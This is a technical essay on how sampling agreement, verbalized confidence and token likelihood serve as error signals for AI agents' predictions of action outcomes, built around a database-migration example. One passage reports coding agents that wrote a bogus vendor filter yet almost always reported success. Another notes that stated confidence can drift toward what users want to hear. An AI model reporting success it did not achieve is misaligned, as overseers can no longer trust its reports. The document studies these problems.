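# Sampling disagreement, verbalized confidence and token likelihood as error signals for AI agents' outcome predictions

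## What is an outcome prediction, and what must a confidence score tell an agent about it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software provides. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a banking agent with four tools, which read a balance and withdraw, deposit and transfer money. A coding agent also writes its own scripts as needed. Many actions are slow and some can't be undone, so it would help to know in advance what an action will do. A language model can attempt this by writing down what a command will produce before it runs. Such a statement is an outcome prediction.

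These predictions are often wrong, so an agent that relies on them also needs a confidence score, a number for how far to trust each prediction. There are three common ways to get one. The model can predict several times, and the share of samples that agree is the score. It can write a confidence level along with its prediction. Or the software around it can read the probability the model assigned to the tokens (word fragments) in its prediction.

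Suppose an agent is about to run a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure while keeping its data. This migration adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address. It may succeed, the database may reject it with a constraint error because two existing customers already share an address, or it may time out. The agent predicts success and has to decide whether that prediction is reliable enough to act on.

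### The language model as a world model

A world model predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, set it apart from the agent, which selects the actions. These are roles, and one language model can play both. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write the environment itself as a probability distribution:

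$$P(s', o' \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $o'$ is the observation, meaning what the agent sees. The observation may not show a change in the state. For example, deleting a file may print nothing, and the consequence then appears only when a later command looks for the file.

A language model has to approximate this distribution from text, which rarely contains the whole state. The migration agent's prompt does not include the two million customer records, yet a single pair of duplicate addresses among them determines the outcome. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) makes the more general point that a fixed prompt can omit the evidence that the next state depends on.

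Even so, the predictions can be quite detailed. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, from terminals to Android apps, and in one example the model predicts the full error trace of a Python script that runs out of memory. The system in *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the migration because it predicts the outcomes of machine-learning programs. Ko and colleagues trained a small model on 497,056 logged programs. Given a program, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit, it predicts first the type of error (one of 82 classes, including "no error"), then the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program will write a submission. On 1,700 programs held out of training, it predicted the error class correctly 86.4% of the time and the terminal output 77.9% of the time. A much larger model that they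 only prompted scored 57.2% and 41.1%.

More than a fifth of the predicted outputs were still wrong, so the system has a gate, a rule that uses a confidence threshold to determine whether the system accepts a prediction, checks it or withholds an action. Here, checking a prediction means running the program.

### Four things to be right about

"Will this work?" can mean several things for the migration agent, and a confidence score answers at most one of them at a time.

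An outcome prediction can be a prediction that the tool call is correct, meaning that it uses the right function with the right arguments. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) judge this by parsing the call and comparing its structure with a reference answer, without running it. A correct call can still end in a constraint error, and a call to the wrong database may run without any error.

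What the action will produce is a separate matter, and it is the one an outcome prediction addresses. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a formula that keeps the two apart. They write the uncertainty of one turn as a sum,

$$U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i),$$

where $A$ stands for actions, $O$ for observations and $E$ for the state of the environment, part of which the agent can see only through its tools. The first term is about which action the agent will choose, the second about how the environment will respond. An agent can be certain which command to issue and have no idea what the command will do.

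An agent can also predict whether the whole task will succeed. Ivanov and colleagues let coding agents run a fictional company's business software, under a policy of ordering only from American vendors. One agent wrote a filter that accepted a vendor if its name contained "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". A prediction that this code would run without error would have been correct, but the task failed. The agents almost always reported success. For predictions of task success, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the quantity that a score should match as $q_t = P(Y=1 \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$, the probability of eventual success ($Y=1$) given the history so far. This probability can fall after a harmful action and recover after a useful one.

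Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give the wrong probability for the whole task when the steps' outcomes depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly reports 0.5 for each. The product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In the migration, a backup and the schema change might both depend on the same overloaded server, which would make them likely to fail together.

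The last target is the truth of an answer to a question, such as whether a particular database system locks a table while it adds a uniqueness constraint. The answer is in the manual, and nothing the agent does changes it. As Oh and colleagues complain, most research on confidence scores concerns such questions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the target least like the agent's problem.

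A confidence score that works for question answering may not work for outcome predictions. Ye and colleagues found that models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97 in function calls, against 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions, and that repeated samples fell into an average of 3.4 distinct groups instead of 6.4. Methods that rely on differences among samples therefore have less variation to measure in function calls. Tasks with many acceptable outputs have the opposite problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when questions have several valid answers, correct answers look more uncertain, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. This problem seems especially likely with predicted terminal output. The log of a successful migration contains timings that nobody could foresee, so ten predicted logs may differ in every line even though they all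 show the migration succeeding.

### Ignorance and chance

An agent can be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the environment is random. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) starts from the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible, meaning that more data or information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the textbook example of a fair coin, where no amount of training can improve on a prediction of 50% heads.

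Suppose the customer table is clean and the only remaining risk is that the network connection to the database times out, which happens in one run out of five. A perfect world model gives success a probability of 0.8 and timeout 0.2, so about two out of ten sampled predictions will be timeouts. A model that predicted success all ten times would look more consistent, but it would be worse because it would leave out the timeouts. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for environments with randomness, therefore requires a world model to learn a distribution over next states rather than a single next state.

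Randomness also limits how often any prediction can be right. If the agent takes one random sample as its prediction, it will match the actual run with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Always picking the more likely outcome raises this to 0.8, the maximum possible. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum the Bayes accuracy.

The trouble for a confidence score is that ignorance and chance can yield the same number. Imagine one agent that knows the connection stalls half the time, and another that knows the connection is sound but not whether the table contains duplicates. Both rightly give success a probability of 0.5. The standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues set out, separates them:

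$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy within each plausible model} + \text{disagreement between the models}$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a fifty-fifty split has one bit. For the first agent, the whole bit is in the first term, and the agent should find a better connection. For the second, it is all in the disagreement term, because one plausible version of the world guarantees success and the other guarantees a constraint error. That agent needs one query that counts duplicate addresses. But a deployed language model is a single model, so if it is treated as the only plausible one, the disagreement term is zero and all of its ignorance counts as noise.

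Sampling does not avoid this problem. The variation among samples comes from the random choice of tokens. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that this variation can be interpreted as the model's uncertainty about the world only by assuming that the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it.

Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the division blurs for interactive agents, because what counts as reducible depends on what the agent can still ask or look up. That seems right for the flaky connection, which an agent could test before it starts. The division still helps an agent choose its next step, as the duplicate query shows, even if no score cleanly separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

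### Ranking, calibration and the decision to trust

One run cannot show whether 0.8 was the right number, because a single outcome does not reveal the probability behind it. Evaluation requires many predictions. Here are five invented ones.

| Migration | Predicted | What happened | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | 0.95 |
| B | success | constraint error | 0.90 |
| C | constraint error | constraint error | 0.80 |
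| D | success | success | 0.60 |
| E | timeout | success | 0.40 |

Predictions A, C and D are correct, and B and E are wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three correct and two wrong predictions make six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but lower than B. The correct prediction therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

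AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.67, but a gate that accepts predictions with confidence above 0.5 would then reject them all.

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If A, B and C are in one bin and D and E in another, the first bin has an average confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the second has 0.5 for both. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.217 = 0.13$. With a separate bin for each prediction it would be 0.39, so an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were binned.

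The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The five predictions score 0.2345. Reporting 0.6, the share of correct predictions, every time would have scored 0.24, so varying the confidence improved the score by only 0.0055. The main reason is B, which contributes 0.81 of the total squared error of 1.17.

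A score can also be perfectly calibrated yet give an agent no way to tell which predictions to doubt. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and a method that assigns 0.5 to every prediction. The ECE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because every correct prediction has the same score as every incorrect one.

AUROC can also mislead, because a model can score poorly even when its probabilities are perfect. If an agent runs a hundred identical migrations over the flaky connection, a perfect world model reports 0.8 for each, and its AUROC is 0.5 as well. AUROC depends on how much the cases differ, and Ye and colleagues warn that it can be lower on a mixture of tasks than on any of them alone.

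Both properties matter in selective prediction, where an agent acts on a prediction only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of predictions the agent acts on, and should lower the error rate among them. In the table, if the agent acts on every prediction, 40% are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, it acts on four predictions, and 25% are wrong. At 0.75, the error rate rises to 33% because the agent discards D, which was right, and keeps B, which was wrong.

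Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Ye and colleagues consider calibration secondary to ranking for abstention, because rescaling can later correct the scores without changing their order. Raghu and colleagues argue that handing a task to a human, or deferring it, depends on the probability scale. For example, if a failed migration costs fifty times as much as a rehearsal on a copy of the database, and the rehearsal would catch the failure, skipping the rehearsal saves money on average only when the chance of failure is below 2%. An agent cannot apply that rule if it has only a ranking. But when there are enough past runs to rescale the scores, good ranking is harder to achieve than good calibration.

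The right threshold may also depend on what the model predicts. Ko and colleagues set separate thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures, because a failing program usually crashes within seconds while a successful one trains to completion. They never run a program with a predicted timeout. Errors have different consequences in a migration on live data, where a wrongly predicted success can take the service down and a wrongly predicted constraint error leads to an unnecessary rehearsal.

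These measurements describe only the cases that produced them. Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks, tools or environment used to fit a score and those in which an agent uses it. Suppose an updated migration tool gives up on a locked table after five seconds instead of a minute. The commands look the same and the model may be as confident as before, but migrations that used to succeed now time out, and an agent using a threshold chosen from last year's logs still runs them. Matta and colleagues describe calibration as a property of a score together with a set of cases. MLE-World's accuracy is limited in the same way, because its 1,700 test programs were new but addressed the same 17 tasks it had trained on.

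## How are the three confidence scores computed, and what does each measure?

Suppose the software around the migration agent asks the model ten times what the script will do. Six replies predict success, three a constraint error and one a timeout. In one of the replies that predict success, the model writes that it is 90% confident, and the token "success", which comes after a page of reasoning, has a probability of 0.98. The agent has four scores for one prediction: a majority share of 0.6, an entropy of about 0.90, a verbalized confidence of 0.9 and a likelihood score of 0.98. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would accept the prediction if it used the verbalized confidence or the likelihood score, but reject it if it used the majority share.

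### Counting samples

To measure sampling agreement, the software sends the same prompt $n$ times and extracts the predicted outcome $y_i$ from each reply. The support for an outcome $y$ is the share of replies that predict it:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The majority share is the largest of these values. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses the vote to choose an answer and suggests that the level of agreement can also be used to estimate uncertainty.

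When an agent has already made its prediction, the relevant score is the support for that prediction. If it predicted a timeout, the support is 0.1, even though the majority share is 0.6. Matta and colleagues compute the score this way from 16 samples, leaving out refusals and unfinished replies. Excluding these can raise the score. If two more migration traces had run out of room, the support for success would be 6 out of 12 with them counted and 6 out of 10 without them. Running out of room may itself be a sign that the case is hard.

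Entropy uses all the shares at once:

$$H = -\sum_y \hat{p}(y)\ln \hat{p}(y) = 0.6(0.511) + 0.3(1.204) + 0.1(2.303) \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural, and 0.90 nats equals 1.30 bits. Entropy is 0 if all samples agree and $\ln 3 = 1.10$ if they split evenly among three outcomes. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Higher entropy means less confidence, so the software has to reverse its sign before ranking predictions by confidence.

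Entropy can distinguish cases with the same majority share. Six successes and four constraint errors give 0.67 nats, while six successes and four different failures give 1.23. But each prompt has only one entropy value. For the same migration, it is 0.90 nats whether the agent predicted success or a timeout, so it can't show which prediction is better.

Ten is also a small number of samples. Even if three outcomes were equally likely, the majority share of ten samples could not fall below 0.4. An outcome with a true probability of 0.05 would be missing from all ten samples about 60% of the time, which is a serious problem if that outcome is a database outage.

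The count measures how much the prediction depends on the random choice of tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. They say their method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception. The migration agent could make a consistent error too. Its prompt lacks the customer records, so the agent may assume in all ten traces that no two customers share an address. The majority share is then 1.0 and the entropy 0, but the migration can still fail.

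Samples can also disagree because the question is unclear. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some replies named Robert Borden and others named Arthur Meighen, who replaced him that July. The replies contained the relevant dates but interpreted "in 1920" differently. "Will the migration succeed?" is similarly ambiguous, since a script can exit without an error and leave the new rule switched off.

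### Reading token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a likelihood score uses the probabilities of the tokens that it wrote. For a prediction $y$ of $T$ tokens in response to a prompt $x$, these multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Ye and colleagues compare three ways of turning these logarithms into a score, namely their sum, their mean and the value for the least likely token. (They write them with a minus sign, as measures of uncertainty.) Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, also use perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the mean and therefore ranks predictions exactly as the mean does.

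The choice matters most when predictions differ in length. For example, one predicted message might have four tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99, and another might have the same four tokens followed by twenty routine ones, each with a probability of 0.98.

| Score, as a probability | 4 tokens | 24 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms (product) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Mean of logarithms (geometric mean) | 0.86 | 0.96 |
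| Least likely token | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The extra tokens lower one score and raise another, even though they carry no information about whether the migration will work. The minimum doesn't change here, but a single unforeseeable token, such as a digit in a predicted running time, could bring it close to zero. Ye and colleagues include the number of tokens as a baseline to detect when a score merely tracks length.

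An agent can remove most of the effect of wording on token likelihood by asking for a label instead of a log. If the prompt lists the possible outcomes as (A) success, (B) constraint error and (C) timeout, the software can read the probability of a single outcome token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in this format. The models had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise the probability of an answer would be divided among its paraphrases.

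A list of outcomes also needs an option for unexpected ones, such as a full disk. The format is less reliable with such an option, because Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Their models date from 2022, and current models may handle the option better.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, produce many more tokens to score. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. In 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, all from one small model, the score mostly measured chain length. After accounting for length, it carried no information about correctness. A likelihood score for an outcome prediction should therefore cover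 only the tokens of the prediction and leave out the reasoning trace, although this creates a different problem, shown by the sum over traces below.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence is the probability a model states when the prompt asks how likely its prediction is to be right. Software parses the number from the reply. The format of the request has a large effect on the score. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three formats on question answering: one answer with one number, two guesses with a probability each, and a full distribution over all possible answers that must sum to 1. On open-ended questions, the distribution includes a "None of the above" entry for everything the model did not list. With this third format, a model predicting the outcome of the migration might write 0.70 for success, 0.20 for a constraint error,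 0.05 for a timeout and 0.05 for anything else.

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error was 0.263 when it gave a single number, 0.178 when it gave two guesses and 0.136 when it gave a full distribution. AUROC also improved, from 0.648 to 0.734 and then 0.760. Wang and colleagues argue that dividing a fixed total among alternatives makes a model consider each of them, while a model giving one number may consider only its own answer. In their illustration of the two-guess format, the probabilities add up to 110%. Rescaling the numbers in software afterwards was not a full substitute for asking the model to make them sum to 100%. On open-ended questions, rescaling cut GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674.

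One can also prompt the model for a decision, "trust" or "abstain", instead of a number, but this ranks predictions in only two groups. Suppose a model writes "trust" for 90% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. A random correct prediction then outranks a random wrong one in 45% of pairs and ties with it in 50%, so the AUROC is 0.70. The greater drawback is that the model sets the threshold, so an agent about to alter a database that has no backup can't apply a stricter one without prompting again.

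Verbalized confidence is a number the model generates as text, such as "90%", and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to state high, round numbers, which change with the wording of the prompt and may shift towards what the user seems to want to hear. Matta and colleagues tested whether stated confidence behaves like a probability. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a reasoning model, asked for its confidence in each answer, and added up the confidence across answers that contradicted one another. The total should be 1, but it was off by 5.06 on average because the model stated near certainty for almost every answer. A migration agent that did the same would report about 0.9 confidence that a migration will succeed in one conversation, and about 0.9 that the same migration will fail with a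 constraint error in the next.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, lies between verbalized confidence and the likelihood scores. The software shows the model the question and the model's own proposed answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the next token instead of the text. Matta and colleagues use the version that ignores all other tokens:

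$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

P(True) is a form of self-evaluation because it is computed from the token probabilities of the model's verdict on its prediction, not those of the prediction itself. An oddly worded prediction may therefore have a low likelihood and still get a high P(True).

Reading the probability does not remove the bias in favour of the model's own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to consider their own samples plausible. In the test of contradictory answers, P(True) missed the correct total by 4.13, only a little less than stated confidence did. In 2022, adding worked examples of true and false answers to the prompt mainly improved calibration, and adding several of the model's other samples could improve its verdicts significantly. Farquhar and colleagues use both, so their prompt would list all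 ten predictions before the model's verdict on the migration. P(True) would then already include some of the evidence from sampling agreement.

### One reasoning trace or many

Without reasoning, sampling and likelihood are two ways to get the same number. If the model's whole reply is one outcome token, and the software samples it at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, each sample is "success" with probability $p$. The share of successes in $n$ samples is then an estimate of $p$ with a standard error of

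$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

Ten calls give a noisy estimate of the token probability, which one call would have given exactly. Reducing the estimate's standard error to 0.05 would take 96 samples. An agent that can read the token probability therefore has no reason to sample in this case.

The match depends on the sampling settings. At temperature $T$, the model samples from probabilities proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Matta and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5, which would turn true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues keep the temperature at 1 but sample only from the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. Success and constraint error together reach 0.9, so this rule would remove the timeout and raise the expected share of success to 0.67. Two agents with the same model can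 therefore report different levels of agreement if their sampling settings differ.

Reasoning changes what the token probability refers to. The model first writes a trace $r$ and then an outcome $y$, and many traces can lead to the same outcome. The probability of the outcome given only the prompt is a sum over all of them, which Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write as

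$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum directly, but sampling can estimate it. Each reply draws a trace with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then an outcome with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$, so the share of replies that predict success approaches $p(y \mid x)$ as the number of samples grows. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes voting over samples as a Monte Carlo method, which replaces a sum with an average over random draws. The probability of the outcome token in one reply is only the last factor, $p(y \mid x, r)$, for the one trace the model wrote.

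That last factor is usually close to 1. Before the outcome token, the trace may already contain "so no duplicates are likely and the migration should succeed", which makes "success" the obvious next word. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In models that answer questions about images, they found that reasoning raised the probability of the final answer by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, a model measures an object as 3 inches long when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the trace converges on it.

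They also tested the explanation by editing the traces. They masked every mention of the final answer in 3,900 traces that contained it, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the stated conclusion inflates the token probability. On a second set of questions, which required mathematics, random masking did considerable damage, so editing traces is useful for studying the problem but doesn't solve it. These results come from question answering, but the mechanism requires only that a conclusion appear before the answer token, as it also does in a trace about a database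 migration.

The four migration scores measure different things. The 0.98 is the probability of "success" given a trace that had already argued for success. The 0.6 is an estimate, from ten traces, of how often the model argues for success. The 0.90 nats measures the spread over all three outcomes and is on a different scale from the other scores. The stated 90% is the model's own report, and chance alone probably doesn't explain why it differs from 0.6. If the model predicted success in 90% of all its traces, ten samples would contain six or fewer predictions of success only about 1.3% of the time.

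An agent can also average the token probabilities over all ten traces. Suppose each trace gives 0.98 to the outcome it argues for and 0.01 to each of the other two. The average for success is then

$$\frac{6 \times 0.98 + 4 \times 0.01}{10} = 0.592$$

which is almost the same as the count. The standard error falls only from 0.155 to 0.150, since nearly all the variation lies between traces. With ten traces in hand, token probabilities add very little. The real difference is between one trace and many, and a likelihood score that covers many traces costs as much as sampling.

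None of this makes 0.6 the chance that the migration will succeed. It estimates only how often the model predicts success.

### Which predictions count as the same?

So far the ten predictions have been simple labels. If the model writes free text instead, the software has to group the predictions that agree before counting them. Exact matching would put ten success logs with different timings in ten separate groups, giving a majority share of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30 nats.

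*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which avoids counting different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

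Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as having the same meaning if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other. They compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, add it to a group if the two match, and start a new group if it matches none. Ten answers require at most 45 pairs of checks. Against 300 hand-labelled cases, the checks were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Those were mostly short answers, and a page of terminal output may be harder to judge.

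The groups then need weights. The simplest weight is the share of samples in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. The alternative adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group $C_i$ and rescales the totals:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Weighting the sampled texts by probability can give badly wrong results when they differ in length, because longer texts tend to have much lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, and the six success logs have 40 tokens each, the three constraint errors 20 and the timeout 10, then the timeout gets 75% of the total weight and success gets less than 1%. Success gets too little weight because the six sampled logs are a tiny fraction of all the ways to write a successful log, while the short timeout message covers nearly everything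 the model would write about timeouts.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by using the average log-probability per token. In the example, each text then has the same weight, 0.8, and the groups return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers admit that this correction has little theoretical justification, and they found that plain counts performed about as well in their question-answering tests. Counts seem safer when the predicted logs differ greatly in length.

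Papers also use "semantic entropy" for different calculations. The estimator in Kuhn et al. (2023) takes an unweighted average of $-\ln p$ over the groups, which gives 1.34 for the migration instead of 0.90. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adds up the logarithms without weights. In its worked example, three groups with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 score about 7.4, although their ordinary entropy is about 0.005 nats. Two groups that hardly ever occur thus make almost perfect agreement look extremely uncertain. An agent that uses a threshold from one of these papers therefore needs to use the same paper's formula.

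Grouping errors can raise or lower the score. Grouping that is too fine separates predictions that agree, which makes the entropy too high. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples said a television service was launched on "1 October 1998" and others said "1998". The strict check separated them because the date implies the year but not the reverse. The same can happen with predicted errors, since "constraint error on the email column" implies "constraint error" but not the reverse. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar failure with two accurate accounts of heating ice that present the details in a different order.

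Fine grouping can even change the prediction. Suppose the software splits the six successes into three pairs, according to whether the predicted log shows a quick run, a slow run or a run with warnings. The three constraint errors are now the largest group, so the majority-vote prediction becomes failure, with a share of 0.3.

Grouping predictions too coarsely hides disagreement. Merging constraint errors and timeouts into "failure" lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.67 nats. That may be harmless if the agent would cancel the migration in both cases, but not if it would remove duplicates after a constraint error and retry after a timeout. If the software groups all texts that mention the same table and command, it may put predictions of success and failure together and report a perfect agreement of 1.0.

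Embeddings can replace entailment checks. The 2024 work on embeddings converts each answer into a vector and averages the similarity of all pairs, so it needs no yes-or-no decision about meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still groups the answers, but by the distances between their vectors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared an embedding method and entailment checks by a large and a specialized model with human grouping, and none of them came closest on every measure. Similar wording seems a risky guide to meaning in terminal output, because "1 constraint violated" and "0 constraints violated" differ by little more than a digit.

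Programs and actions need to be grouped by what they do. The 2025 work on code generation groups programs by their behaviour, using symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths without fixed inputs. Ye and colleagues group function calls by their syntax tree. Lin and colleagues explain that no general rule works, because different database queries can return the same result, and identical calls can return different results if the environment has changed between them. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) does not group tool calls because its tools are simple to call, but notes that calls that can be phrased in many ways would need grouping.

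The most dependable way to group outcome predictions is probably to fix the groups in advance, as MLE-World does with its 82 error classes, so that software can compare labels exactly. Two outcomes should be in different classes if and only if the agent would act differently in response to them.

### Access and cost

The scores also differ in what the software must be able to obtain from the model. Here $n$ is the number of samples.

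| Score | Access | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share or support for a candidate | Text | $n$ |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by counts | Text | $n$, plus grouping |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probabilities | Text and token probabilities | $n$, plus grouping |
| Sum, mean or minimum of log-probabilities; outcome token | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated number, distribution or label | Text | 1, or 2 if asked afterwards |
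| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | 2, or $n+1$ if the prompt lists $n$ samples |

This count includes the call that produces the prediction. The agent needs one more call to score a prediction that is not among the samples.

Sampling and verbalized confidence work with any model that returns text, but token likelihood requires token probabilities, which some models do not provide. Without them, Nan and colleagues could not compute perplexity for GPT-4o, and Farquhar and colleagues used counts of sampled answers for GPT-4. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) used the share of samples that gave the most common answer because two closed models did not provide token probabilities.

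For a reasoning model, the number of calls understates how much compute sampling takes. If each trace has 3,000 tokens, ten samples take about 30,000, while P(True) without further reasoning adds only a short verdict to an existing prediction. Welch and colleagues point out that the samples are independent, so the software can request them at the same time. The delay need not grow tenfold, but the number of tokens does. The 2022 paper on self-consistency recommends starting with 5 or 10 samples, which capture most of the gain in the majority answer's accuracy. Ranking predictions by agreement may take more samples, because with five the most common answer's share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many predictions will tie. If a rehearsal on a copy of the database takes a minute and costs less than ten long traces, the agent should run the rehearsal instead of sampling.

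## Does agreement among samples detect errors better than verbalized confidence?

In the reasoning models that researchers tested in 2026, stated confidence usually ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly better than agreement among samples does, provided both scores use the same number of samples. The claim that agreement works better comes from question answering with models that are now several generations old, and it was largely true for those models.

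### The claim in 2023

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on eight sets of questions about topics such as arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and ethics. Stated confidence detected errors poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4. Most of the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer. It got 93.6% of them right, so its calibration error was only 0.064, but identical scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

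Agreement among samples seemed to detect errors much better than verbalized confidence. The researchers took five answers per question from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed as the score. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of two kinds of stated confidence, each taken from a single reply. In one, the model gives one answer with one confidence number, and in the other it lists several guesses with a probability for each.

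| Questions | One number | List of guesses | Agreement of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Law | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.733 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.652 | 0.730 |

Most of agreement's lead over the list of guesses comes from GSM8K, the mathematics set. Without it, agreement averages 0.681 and the list 0.669, and the list scores higher on two of the four remaining sets. Agreement also required five replies instead of one. Xiong and colleagues concluded that no technique consistently outperformed the others, which is easy to overlook beside a jump from 0.548 to 0.927.

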